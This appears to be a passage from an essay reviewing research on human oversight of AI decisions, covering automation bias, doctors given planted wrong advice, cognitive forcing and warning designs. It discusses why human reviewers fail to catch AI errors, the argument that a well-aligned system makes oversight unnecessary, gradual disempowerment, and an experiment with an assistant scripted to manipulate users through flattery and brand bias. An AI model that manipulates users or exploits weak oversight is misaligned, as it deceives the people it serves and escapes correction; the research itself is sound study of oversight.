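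Koon would divide reasoning into smaller tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or weighing a trade-off, and offer a separate tool for each. Some of these tools need no AI, and a checklist may be better where a reliable one exists. He admits that dividing the work might also make more of it possible to automate, which would conflict with the plan's aim of keeping people in charge.

The pre-conclusive principle most directly addresses careless approval. Under the usual design, the system recommends Omar and then defends its choice, so a surgeon who disagrees has to argue against a finished answer. Koon cites an alternative from the researcher Tim Miller, called hypothesis-driven decision support or "evaluative AI". The surgeon might begin with the hypothesis that Ruth should have the liver because she cannot wait. The system would then supply evidence for and against this and explain the trade-offs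 between giving the liver to her and giving it to Omar. The surgeon could revise the hypothesis, test another one or stop there. The system would never make a recommendation that the surgeon could simply approve.

The system would still influence the result through the evidence it selected. Listing nine points in Omar's favour and two in Ruth's would amount to a recommendation, even if the system didn't name a preferred patient. A hurried surgeon might also ask only about the patient they already preferred. Koon acknowledges that people have many cognitive biases and that a human-AI partnership can have the weaknesses of both. His paper offers principles and examples rather than trials, so it gives a reason to test such tools but doesn't show that they work.

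### Reasons to leave the decision with a person

People often know things that never reach the records. Suppose a nurse has heard that the daughter who was going to look after Omar has moved abroad. If this lowers his expected years with a transplant from 4.8 to 4.2, his gain falls to 2.2, and Ruth should get the liver under either rule. This favours human decisions only if the surgeon hears the news and gives it roughly the right weight, and if there is no easy way to enter it into the system. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, a law review essay by Solove and Matsumi, gives a reason to doubt that such news can always be entered easily. Turning a life into data preserves what is easy to quantify and can lose the reasons behind it. For example, a form that records "carer at home: no" would leave out a neighbour who has offered to move in.

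Other evidence suggests that people catch errors machines miss, but that it is hard to know when to listen to them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions to people and to AI models. The tasks included spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the model Sonnet 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the reverse happened on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tested many automatic rules for choosing between them, but even the best rule in each set-up averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. They had picked tasks that left room for both people and models to improve, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

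Another argument is about who will answer for the decision. Omar's family can reasonably ask why he did not get the liver, and a surgeon who approved the ranking without reading it can only tell them that the computer chose Ruth. Weizenbaum raised this worry in 1972, writing that no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says" and that people therefore had no basis for challenging it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that relying on a language model may leave a person with an opaque answer and no recourse, whereas doctors and lawyers are accountable for their advice and people can contest it.

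That contrast applies better to someone asking a chatbot about a symptom than to a hospital, which remains answerable for the systems it uses. A hospital might even find a published rule easier to defend than a surgeon's impression of two patients. The family needs the reason for the decision, a way to challenge it and someone with the power to correct it. A surgeon who decides each case can provide these, and so can a public body that sets the rule and hears appeals. The argument therefore counts against secret or unchallengeable systems, but it doesn't require a person to approve every transplant.

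Some writers think people partly form their values by deliberating. *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that judgement draws on imagination, reflection and empathy, and so has a moral dimension that calculation lacks. It warns that people who let calculation replace their judgement may come to treat what is right as merely the correct result of a calculation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that users can adopt values from a model's training and its developer's decisions because they mistake its advice for neutral information.

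The liver case shows how deliberation might change a value. A committee may agree to maximise years of life, then meet a patient whose lifelong disability shortens her expected survival. Some members may find that they can't accept a rule that always puts her last. They had no complete ranking of outcomes in advance, and the case helped them form one. If values develop this way, careless approvals hide people's true preferences from a developer and may also keep people from forming the preferences that careful thought would have produced.

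But the committee could learn this from past or imaginary cases, when no liver is waiting to be allocated. A surgeon woken at three in the morning may be less able to think about fairness than a committee meeting in the afternoon. The argument supports regular deliberation about difficult cases by people who can change the rule much more than it supports a compulsory signature on each case. Its claim about lasting moral change also needs evidence from people who have worked with such systems for years. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review relies on a philosophical account of judgement and offers no such evidence.

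*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour and cooperation. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, and people will have less power to make them do so. This could happen gradually, without any AI system seizing power, because each organisation has its own reasons to replace people.

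An organ allocation service needs surgeons and nurses, who could refuse to carry out a rule they found repugnant. Replacing them with machines would remove that restraint. The service would still need the public to donate organs, however, so it would have more reason to keep people's trust than a tax office that can collect money automatically. Dependence on people is also an imperfect protection. Slave owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved, while many states look after pensioners whose labour they no longer need. Laws, votes and moral beliefs also protect people, so the argument from dependence rests on showing that these would weaken once people were no longer needed. Where the argument holds, the people involved must be able to withhold their cooperation, because a reviewer who approves everything gives an institution no reason to take anyone's interests into account.

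### The case for letting the system decide

Defenders of automation start from the faults of human judgement. Solove and Matsumi summarise this case fairly before criticising it. People are biased, slow and easily swayed by irrelevant things. They are also inconsistent, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "noise". For example, two surgeons with the same files may choose different patients for reasons neither would defend.

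Inconsistency can do as much damage as bias. The average squared error of a set of estimates is

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates around their own average. Suppose surgeons' estimates of Omar's gain are correct on average, at 2.8 years, but have a standard deviation of 0.8. Their average squared error is 0.64. A model that always underestimates his gain by 0.4 years has an average squared error of only 0.16, even though the surgeons are unbiased and the model is not.

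There is good evidence that simple rules can predict at least as well as experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. The statistical methods did substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%, with little difference in many of the remaining studies. These results are a strong reason to let a statistical model estimate how long Ruth and Omar would live, but they have no bearing on whether urgency should count for more than years gained.

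Adding a person to an accurate system can also make its decisions worse. In Shi and colleagues' tests, always replacing Sonnet's answer with the committee's would have introduced more errors than it corrected. Assistance did not reliably solve the problem. When people saw three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence, they were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without assistance. Although the researchers caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause and effect, it gives reason to doubt that showing people several options is enough to make them think independently.

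Delay can also lead to deaths, because a donor liver remains usable for only hours. Suppose careful review changes who gets the liver in 50 of 1,000 cases, and each change adds an average of 0.3 years of life. The review adds 15 years in total. If the extra time makes ten livers unusable, and each would have given someone 2.5 years, the review loses 25 years. With these numbers, review is worthwhile only if it makes fewer than six livers unusable. A regular audit of past decisions would not delay any transplants, so the harm from delay is an argument only against requiring approval before each one.

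### Doubts about both positions

Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines decide better than people, and "Better Together Argument" for the claim that people and machines decide better as a team. They think both claims are too optimistic about decisions that affect people's lives.

They object that the first argument treats a machine's decision as a cleaner version of a human one, when the machine may be answering a different question that suits the available data. Their example is a criminal trial. There can be a correct answer to whether the defendant is guilty, but the right length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for. A tool that predicts reoffending cannot determine how much reoffending should matter, and its score may draw attention away from that question. The prediction is also hard to check, because what happens in prison can affect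 whether the person reoffends.

They also point out that a biased machine repeats its bias wherever it is used. The model underestimates Omar's gain by 0.4 years, putting it at 2.4, just below Ruth's 2.5. If it makes the same error for everyone with his condition, those patients will lose every close case in every hospital that uses it. The surgeons make larger errors, but theirs affect different patients. The average error doesn't reflect this difference. But if somebody looks for a consistent error, it is easier to find and correct than scattered ones.

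Solove and Matsumi's doubts about "better together" apply equally to augmentation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, partly because it gave the judge "more complete information". The court required warnings about the tool's limits, but Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača in which those warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions. They also cite Ben Green's finding that people give extra weight to whatever factors an algorithm emphasises. This could happen even with a pre-conclusive tool. A surgeon who sees precise survival estimates may give less thought to fairness, even though the system has not recommended a patient.

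Their scepticism goes too far in places. They say that machines are good at consistency but struggle with the compromises that decisions such as college admissions require. This describes a scoring formula better than a current language model, which can list competing considerations and suggest a compromise. Their argument holds up better on the question of whether anyone should give such a model authority over the decision. They concede that machines can help human judgement, but they offer no detailed plan for combining the two. Their case against machines also does not show that a person, such as a tired surgeon, will make a wise moral choice.

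### If the system already had the right values

The most ambitious argument for automation is that a well-aligned system would make oversight unnecessary. If a system knew more than its overseers and reliably pursued the values they would endorse after reflection, their corrections would usually make its decisions worse. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the dispute is about whether they could be true and how anyone would know.

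People who have reflected carefully may still disagree about Ruth and Omar. A system can align with both those who put urgency first and those who want to save the most years only by adopting a compromise, which someone with the authority to do so has to choose. If people also form their values by deliberating, the system will need to take account of later changes in those values, so people must keep deliberating somewhere.

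The hospital would also need evidence that the system was well aligned. A record of approvals from surgeons who didn't read the files would provide very little. The hospital could get better evidence from independent audits and from testing the system on difficult cases that informed people had already deliberated on. It might then reasonably stop asking surgeons to approve each allocation. It would still have to retest the system after an update or a change in the kinds of patients it treated, and it would need the power to switch the system off if the results were bad.

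## Experiments in which people receive wrong advice from an AI

Experimenters can measure how much people rely on an AI's advice by planting errors in it. In the usual design, some participants receive correct advice, some receive wrong advice and some receive none. The experimenter assigns the advice at random, so differences between the groups' results must come from the advice or from chance.

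The group without advice matters because people also make mistakes on their own. Suppose 60% of doctors diagnose a case correctly without help, and only 35% do so after wrong advice. The advice lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. Although 65% of the advised doctors were wrong, about 40% would have been wrong without it.

Experimenters also have to count how often people reject correct advice. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who accepts everything lets 10 errors through. A suspicious reviewer might correct eight of those errors but also overturn 18 of the 90 correct answers, leaving 20 errors. If experimenters counted only how often people followed wrong advice, the suspicious reviewer would score better.

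More generally, if an AI is right in a share q of cases, a reviewer improves on it only when

(1 − q) × c > q × s

where c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and s is the share of correct answers the reviewer spoils. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, c has to be more than nine times s. At 98%, it has to be more than 49 times s. The suspicious reviewer, with a c of 0.8 and an s of 0.2, would improve only an AI that was right less than 80% of the time.

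### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations that 22 of the doctors saw for three of the six cases. The other 22 doctors saw unmodified recommendations.

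Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 73.3% in the group with planted errors and 84.9% in the other group. The difference was 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average understates the harm from a wrong recommendation, because doctors in the error group still had sound advice on half their cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the average probably also includes doctors who never saw the errors.

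The size of the drop also depends on the marking scheme, which differs between the trial's two public registrations. In the AEA RCT Registry entry, *Trust or Verify* (2025), the best leading diagnosis earns two points. In *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, MedPath's copy of the ClinicalTrials.gov entry, it earns 18, and each correct supporting finding earns one. A doctor who reasoned well but accepted a wrong diagnosis would lose far more under the ClinicalTrials.gov scheme.

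The trial's secondary measure avoids this problem by scoring only the leading diagnosis. Doctors averaged 76.1% with planted errors and 90.5% without, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment. According to the ClinicalTrials.gov entry, a reasonable alternative earns half marks, so these figures are average marks rather than shares of correct diagnoses.

The trial had no group without AI. It showed how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not whether flawed advice made them do worse than they would have done on their own.

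Experience seems to protect people to some extent. Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment with 27 radiologists, which EDPS uses as its example of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the detailed results. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting how to classify each mammogram. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

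| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that had only seen the system give correct suggestions could therefore wrongly conclude that its newest radiologists were overseeing it reliably.

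Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' reasoning about written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fifty doctors took part, and their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. These scores don't show whether the doctors rejected good answers or never obtained them, since a hurried question may produce a worse answer than a researcher's careful prompt.

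### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps reasoning about the whole.

Three experiments tested the idea on 1,372 participants in total, including those in a small online replication. Everyone answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Gizmodo gives a well-known question of this type: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, but many people are tempted to say 100.

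Participants typed their own answers and could open a chat with GPT-4o on the same screen for help. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

The first experiment had 359 participants. The 121 who had no assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

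The last figure, four out of five consultations, overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many people give the same wrong answers without help. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, and people consulted the assistant on 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat had no effect, the wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per 100 consultations. In most of the remaining cases, the person would probably have been wrong anyway, and the assistant confirmed the mistake.

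The assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to be assigned more wrong answers. Participants received no feedback on whether an answer was right, so they could only have learned that the assistant was unreliable by checking its reasoning.

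The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per question. The third had 450, some of whom earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. The figures below cover only questions on which people opened the chat.

| Experiment and condition | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) |
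|---|---|---|---|
| First, with assistant | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The difference in the last column measures how well people tell good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed this difference, so the negative figure may be due to chance. Rewards and feedback raised it substantially, making people more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice. They rejected more than twice as much of the wrong advice and followed slightly more of the correct advice.

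Wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably. Each participant in this experiment answered one question without the assistant. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy on that question from 42.4% to 64.2%, and accuracy on questions with wrong advice from 30.7% to 45.5%. The gap between the two therefore grew from 11.7 to 18.7 percentage points. Because the experiment combined rewards with feedback, it can't show which one helped. That matters to employers, who can pay a bonus more easily than they can tell reviewers within seconds whether each decision was right.

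These follow rates roughly indicate how much a developer could learn from approvals. In the first experiment, people were only 1.16 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. With rewards and feedback, the ratio rose to 1.60. Rejections were more informative, because people were 2.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one in the first experiment, and 5.4 times as likely with rewards and feedback. The ratios in an office could be quite different, because the questions in these experiments had factual answers and participants had to type a reply rather than click "approve".

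"Surrender" may be too strong for some of this behaviour. Across the experiments, people adopted the assistant's answer in 73.2% of the consultations in which it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender. But they didn't record how participants reached their answers, so someone who worked through the assistant's rationale and found it convincing would also count as surrendering.

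Differences between participants support Shaw and Nave's interpretation. People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) followed fewer. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the rational choice.

### When the AI gives its reasons

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and Boussioux (2025) used a field experiment to test whether explanations help people oversee AI recommendations. The 228 evaluators, whom the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes as 72 experts and 156 community screeners, made 3,002 decisions about 48 real entries to a health equity competition run by MIT Solve. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. One group of evaluators saw its recommendations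 with written reasons, another saw them without reasons, and a third worked without AI.

Screeners who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to side with it, especially when it recommended rejection. Written reasons increased their reliance on it. Agreement was higher when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that people took a coherent explanation as a sign of a sound recommendation. This only partially supports the idea that a fluent style can lead people to approve an output, because the researchers randomised whether reasons appeared but apparently not how persuasive they were.

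The result has changed between versions of the work. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's subjective reasons for failing a proposal agreed with it more, particularly in the group without explanations. The 2025 version emphasises that explanations increased reliance on the AI. *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a press article about a later version that APH Networks reposted from Computerworld, reports that evaluators deferred more often to incorrect recommendations when these came with reasons, and did better without them.

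The 2025 version also found that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. Advice with explanations could still be worse than advice alone, even if both are better than no advice. But the change between versions is a good reason to treat the effect of explanations as unsettled.

Errors are also harder to define here than in a medical case. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, four human experts set the benchmark for correct decisions. An evaluator who disagreed with them might still have spotted a proposal that would have succeeded. The experiment therefore resembles choosing a system's values more than the medical trials do, but its error counts depend on trusting the four experts.

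AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports another experiment, in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and to 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations. The difference was not statistically significant. An office that adds explanations to help its staff catch the system's mistakes should therefore test whether the explanations help.

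### Advice that fits a stereotype

Some experiments have found no general deference to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. People also followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group, and this selective adherence was about equally strong for the algorithm and the expert.

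The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither general deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, although civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, such as their training.

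These results conflict less with Shaw and Nave's than they appear to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. If people defer heavily to both, that comparison will show no automation bias, even though nobody is checking the advice. Shaw and Nave compared correct advice with wrong advice, so their experiments can show deference but not whether a human adviser would have misled people just as easily.

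Selective adherence could do more damage than inattention if a developer trains a system on the reviewers' decisions. Suppose a housing official approves low rankings for applicants from one ethnic group without checking them, but questions every high ranking for that group. The official would override the system regularly, so the records would look like those of a careful reviewer. Because the overrides would all lower that group's rankings, training on them would teach the system the official's prejudice.

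### Whether people and AI do better together

Many experiments compare a person working with an AI against the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

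The results behind the average varied widely between tasks. Combining people with AI tended to worsen results when the task was to make a decision. Combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, although few of the experiments studied creation. Combinations also tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

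The inequality for c and s helps explain this. With rewards and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants corrected 37.1% of the assistant's wrong answers. They also rejected 7.8% of its correct ones, and since each question had only one right answer, each of these rejections produced a wrong answer. The ratio of c to s is about 4.8, so reviewers who behaved this way would increase accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 83% of the time, and would reduce it if the AI was right more often. This rough estimate assumes that both percentages stay the same whatever the AI's error rate.

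Most of the experiments in this meta-analysis predate current language models, and later reviews have not settled the question for these systems. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model, and found ten that met their criteria. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, the model raised scores by an average of 4.88 percentage points (confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). But the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a similar new study would fall, ran from a loss of 31.65 points to a gain of 41.42, so wide that a hospital could learn very little from it about what to expect.

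The two studies of diagnostic accuracy were even less informative. In their combined results, clinicians with a model were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74. Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of the output contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI.

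According to Medical Economics, a perspective essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. This agrees with the earlier meta-analysis, but the claim is conditional and concerns average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth keeping if the few errors they catch are the most harmful ones.

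### Applying the results to ordinary work

Researchers usually plant far more errors than an office would expect from a system it chose to buy. The errors affected half of the cases in the error group of the Pakistani trial, about half of the assistant's answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. The average harm in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to the average harm at work. If a flawed recommendation lowers a doctor's score by 28 points, but only 2% of recommendations are flawed, the average loss is about half a point.

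However, each error could do more harm at work than in an experiment. Reviewers who rarely encounter errors have less reason to check for them, so they may miss a larger share. But staff have some advantages over participants because they know their patients or applicants and can ask a colleague. None of these experiments varied the error rate over a realistic range, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

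The experiments were also short. The doctors worked for 75 minutes and Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven questions, whereas complacency may build up over months of reliable service. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment used ten correct suggestions to simulate that experience. Most of the medical experiments also used static written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from such cases. A doctor with a patient in the room can ask another question when a suggestion seems odd, but also has less time to think about it.

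Participants seldom bear the consequences of a mistake. The patients in the Pakistani trial were fictitious, and the largest guaranteed reward for a correct answer in Shaw and Nave's experiments was 20 cents. A doctor who could harm a real patient and face a lawsuit might check more carefully. But that doctor may also have less time to check, with many patients waiting and a manager tracking how quickly they are seen.

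## Experiments on designs meant to keep people thinking

Designers can try to reduce this deference by changing what reviewers see when they decide, and managers can try by changing the job. Most of the experiments test changes to what reviewers see, probably because researchers can make those more easily than changes to the job. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, describe the results of such remedies as mixed. Some remedies seem to make overreliance worse by implying that the AI suits the person's task better than it does.

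### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who are about to settle on the first plausible diagnosis. Its advocates think people rarely weigh each AI recommendation and instead follow or ignore the system based on their general opinion of it. A forced pause is meant to break that habit.

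*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that later work on forcing cites. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of questions.

There were six designs, and each participant used two of them. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three were forcing designs. In the first, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

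| Result | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people without AI still did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly, so these results provide no evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

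Forcing made no significant difference over all the questions combined. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with explanations alone. Chance could explain this gap. If the gap is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time, because people would make more mistakes by rejecting good advice than they would avoid by rejecting bad advice.

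The wait also takes a lot of time for each error it prevents when errors are rare. An official with forty files a day would spend 20 minutes a day waiting. If 2% of the recommendations were wrong and forcing helped as much as it did in the experiment, the office would get one extra correct decision for about every two hours of waiting. Any good advice lost would reduce that benefit.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though not significantly. The trade-off was clearer in individual ratings, where participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that chooses software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with reviewers who miss more errors.

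Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing helped people high in this trait more. On questions where the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct answers, which included the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. The rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups got better at choosing the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 percentage points, so how unequal the benefit was depends on the measure used.

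*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a less encouraging trial, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

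According to Neely, having one group of physicians form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Neely gives no margin of error for the difference, and the groups must have been small, so the trial is better evidence that answering first can fail to help than that it does harm.

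The last block was also unusual because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the images. A physician who answered first may have formed a wrong opinion from the misleading material, and forcing an initial answer does not protect against that. The AI was always wrong in that block, so an accuracy of 58% means the physicians rejected its answer more often than not. The researchers call the trial initial evidence, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

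Answering first helps only if the reviewer's own answer is reasonably good. People in the meal experiment could find the right ingredient on their own about half the time. A housing official who can't predict jail bookings from a file would gain little from writing down a guess before seeing the score.

AI agents complicate the method because they often ask a person to approve a plan with many steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about such plans on 214 people reviewing AI-assisted writing. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. Three of the five plans and drafts contained planted errors.

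Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group that answered them accepted the fewest flawed outputs, but the difference was significant only when compared with the group that answered "what if" questions, not with the group that had no questions. The groups reported similar mental effort. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though the group that answered them accepted the most flawed outputs.

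A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite result. In this analysis, the questions about assumptions were associated with less than half the odds of accurate feedback, compared with no questions. The four groups were in the exact reverse order of the raw results, and the tasks with planted errors appeared easier instead of harder. This may be because one analysis coded correct answers as incorrect. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for or against questions about plans.

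### Warning people where to look

A warning requires less effort from reviewers than forcing does, because it shows them which outputs need attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder's copy of the trial registration, participants had to be registered in Pakistan and have at least ten hours of training in using language models.

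Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy score for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green traffic light and based on the average rating from three language models from different families.

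Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. If the whole improvement came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points.

This is the most encouraging result for a design aimed at doctors, but it does not show that they deliberated more. A doctor who saw a warning may have reread the case, or may just have trusted the warning instead of ChatGPT. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show whether the accuracy reminder helped. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for other models to spot than mistakes that all the models tend to make.

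A warning light can also lead people to skip whatever it doesn't flag. The reviewer in the earlier example loses $500 from a missed error, spends $2 on each check and finds 80% of the errors in the files checked. At an error rate of 2%, this reviewer checks every file, and four errors per thousand files get through. If a light flags a tenth of the files, including 80% of the bad ones, checking an unflagged file saves only $1.78 on average, less than the check costs. The reviewer then skips the unflagged files, and about seven errors per thousand files get through.

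If the error rate is 0.4%, however, the same reviewer would check nothing without the light, and again four errors per thousand would get through. The light makes it worthwhile to check the flagged files, which reduces errors to about 1.4 per thousand. A warning is therefore most useful where people have stopped checking, and it can do harm where they still check everything.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared a plain warning with one that required a reply. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with an assistant that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them, for instance with flattery or bias towards a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. Participants made the choice that the assistant was steering them towards 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% of the time with warnings at the moment of manipulation.

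When people also had to write a response to the warning, the researchers detected no improvement over having no warning. They suggest that writing it competed for the attention people needed to examine the assistant's message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Briefing people beforehand did not clearly reduce compliance either.

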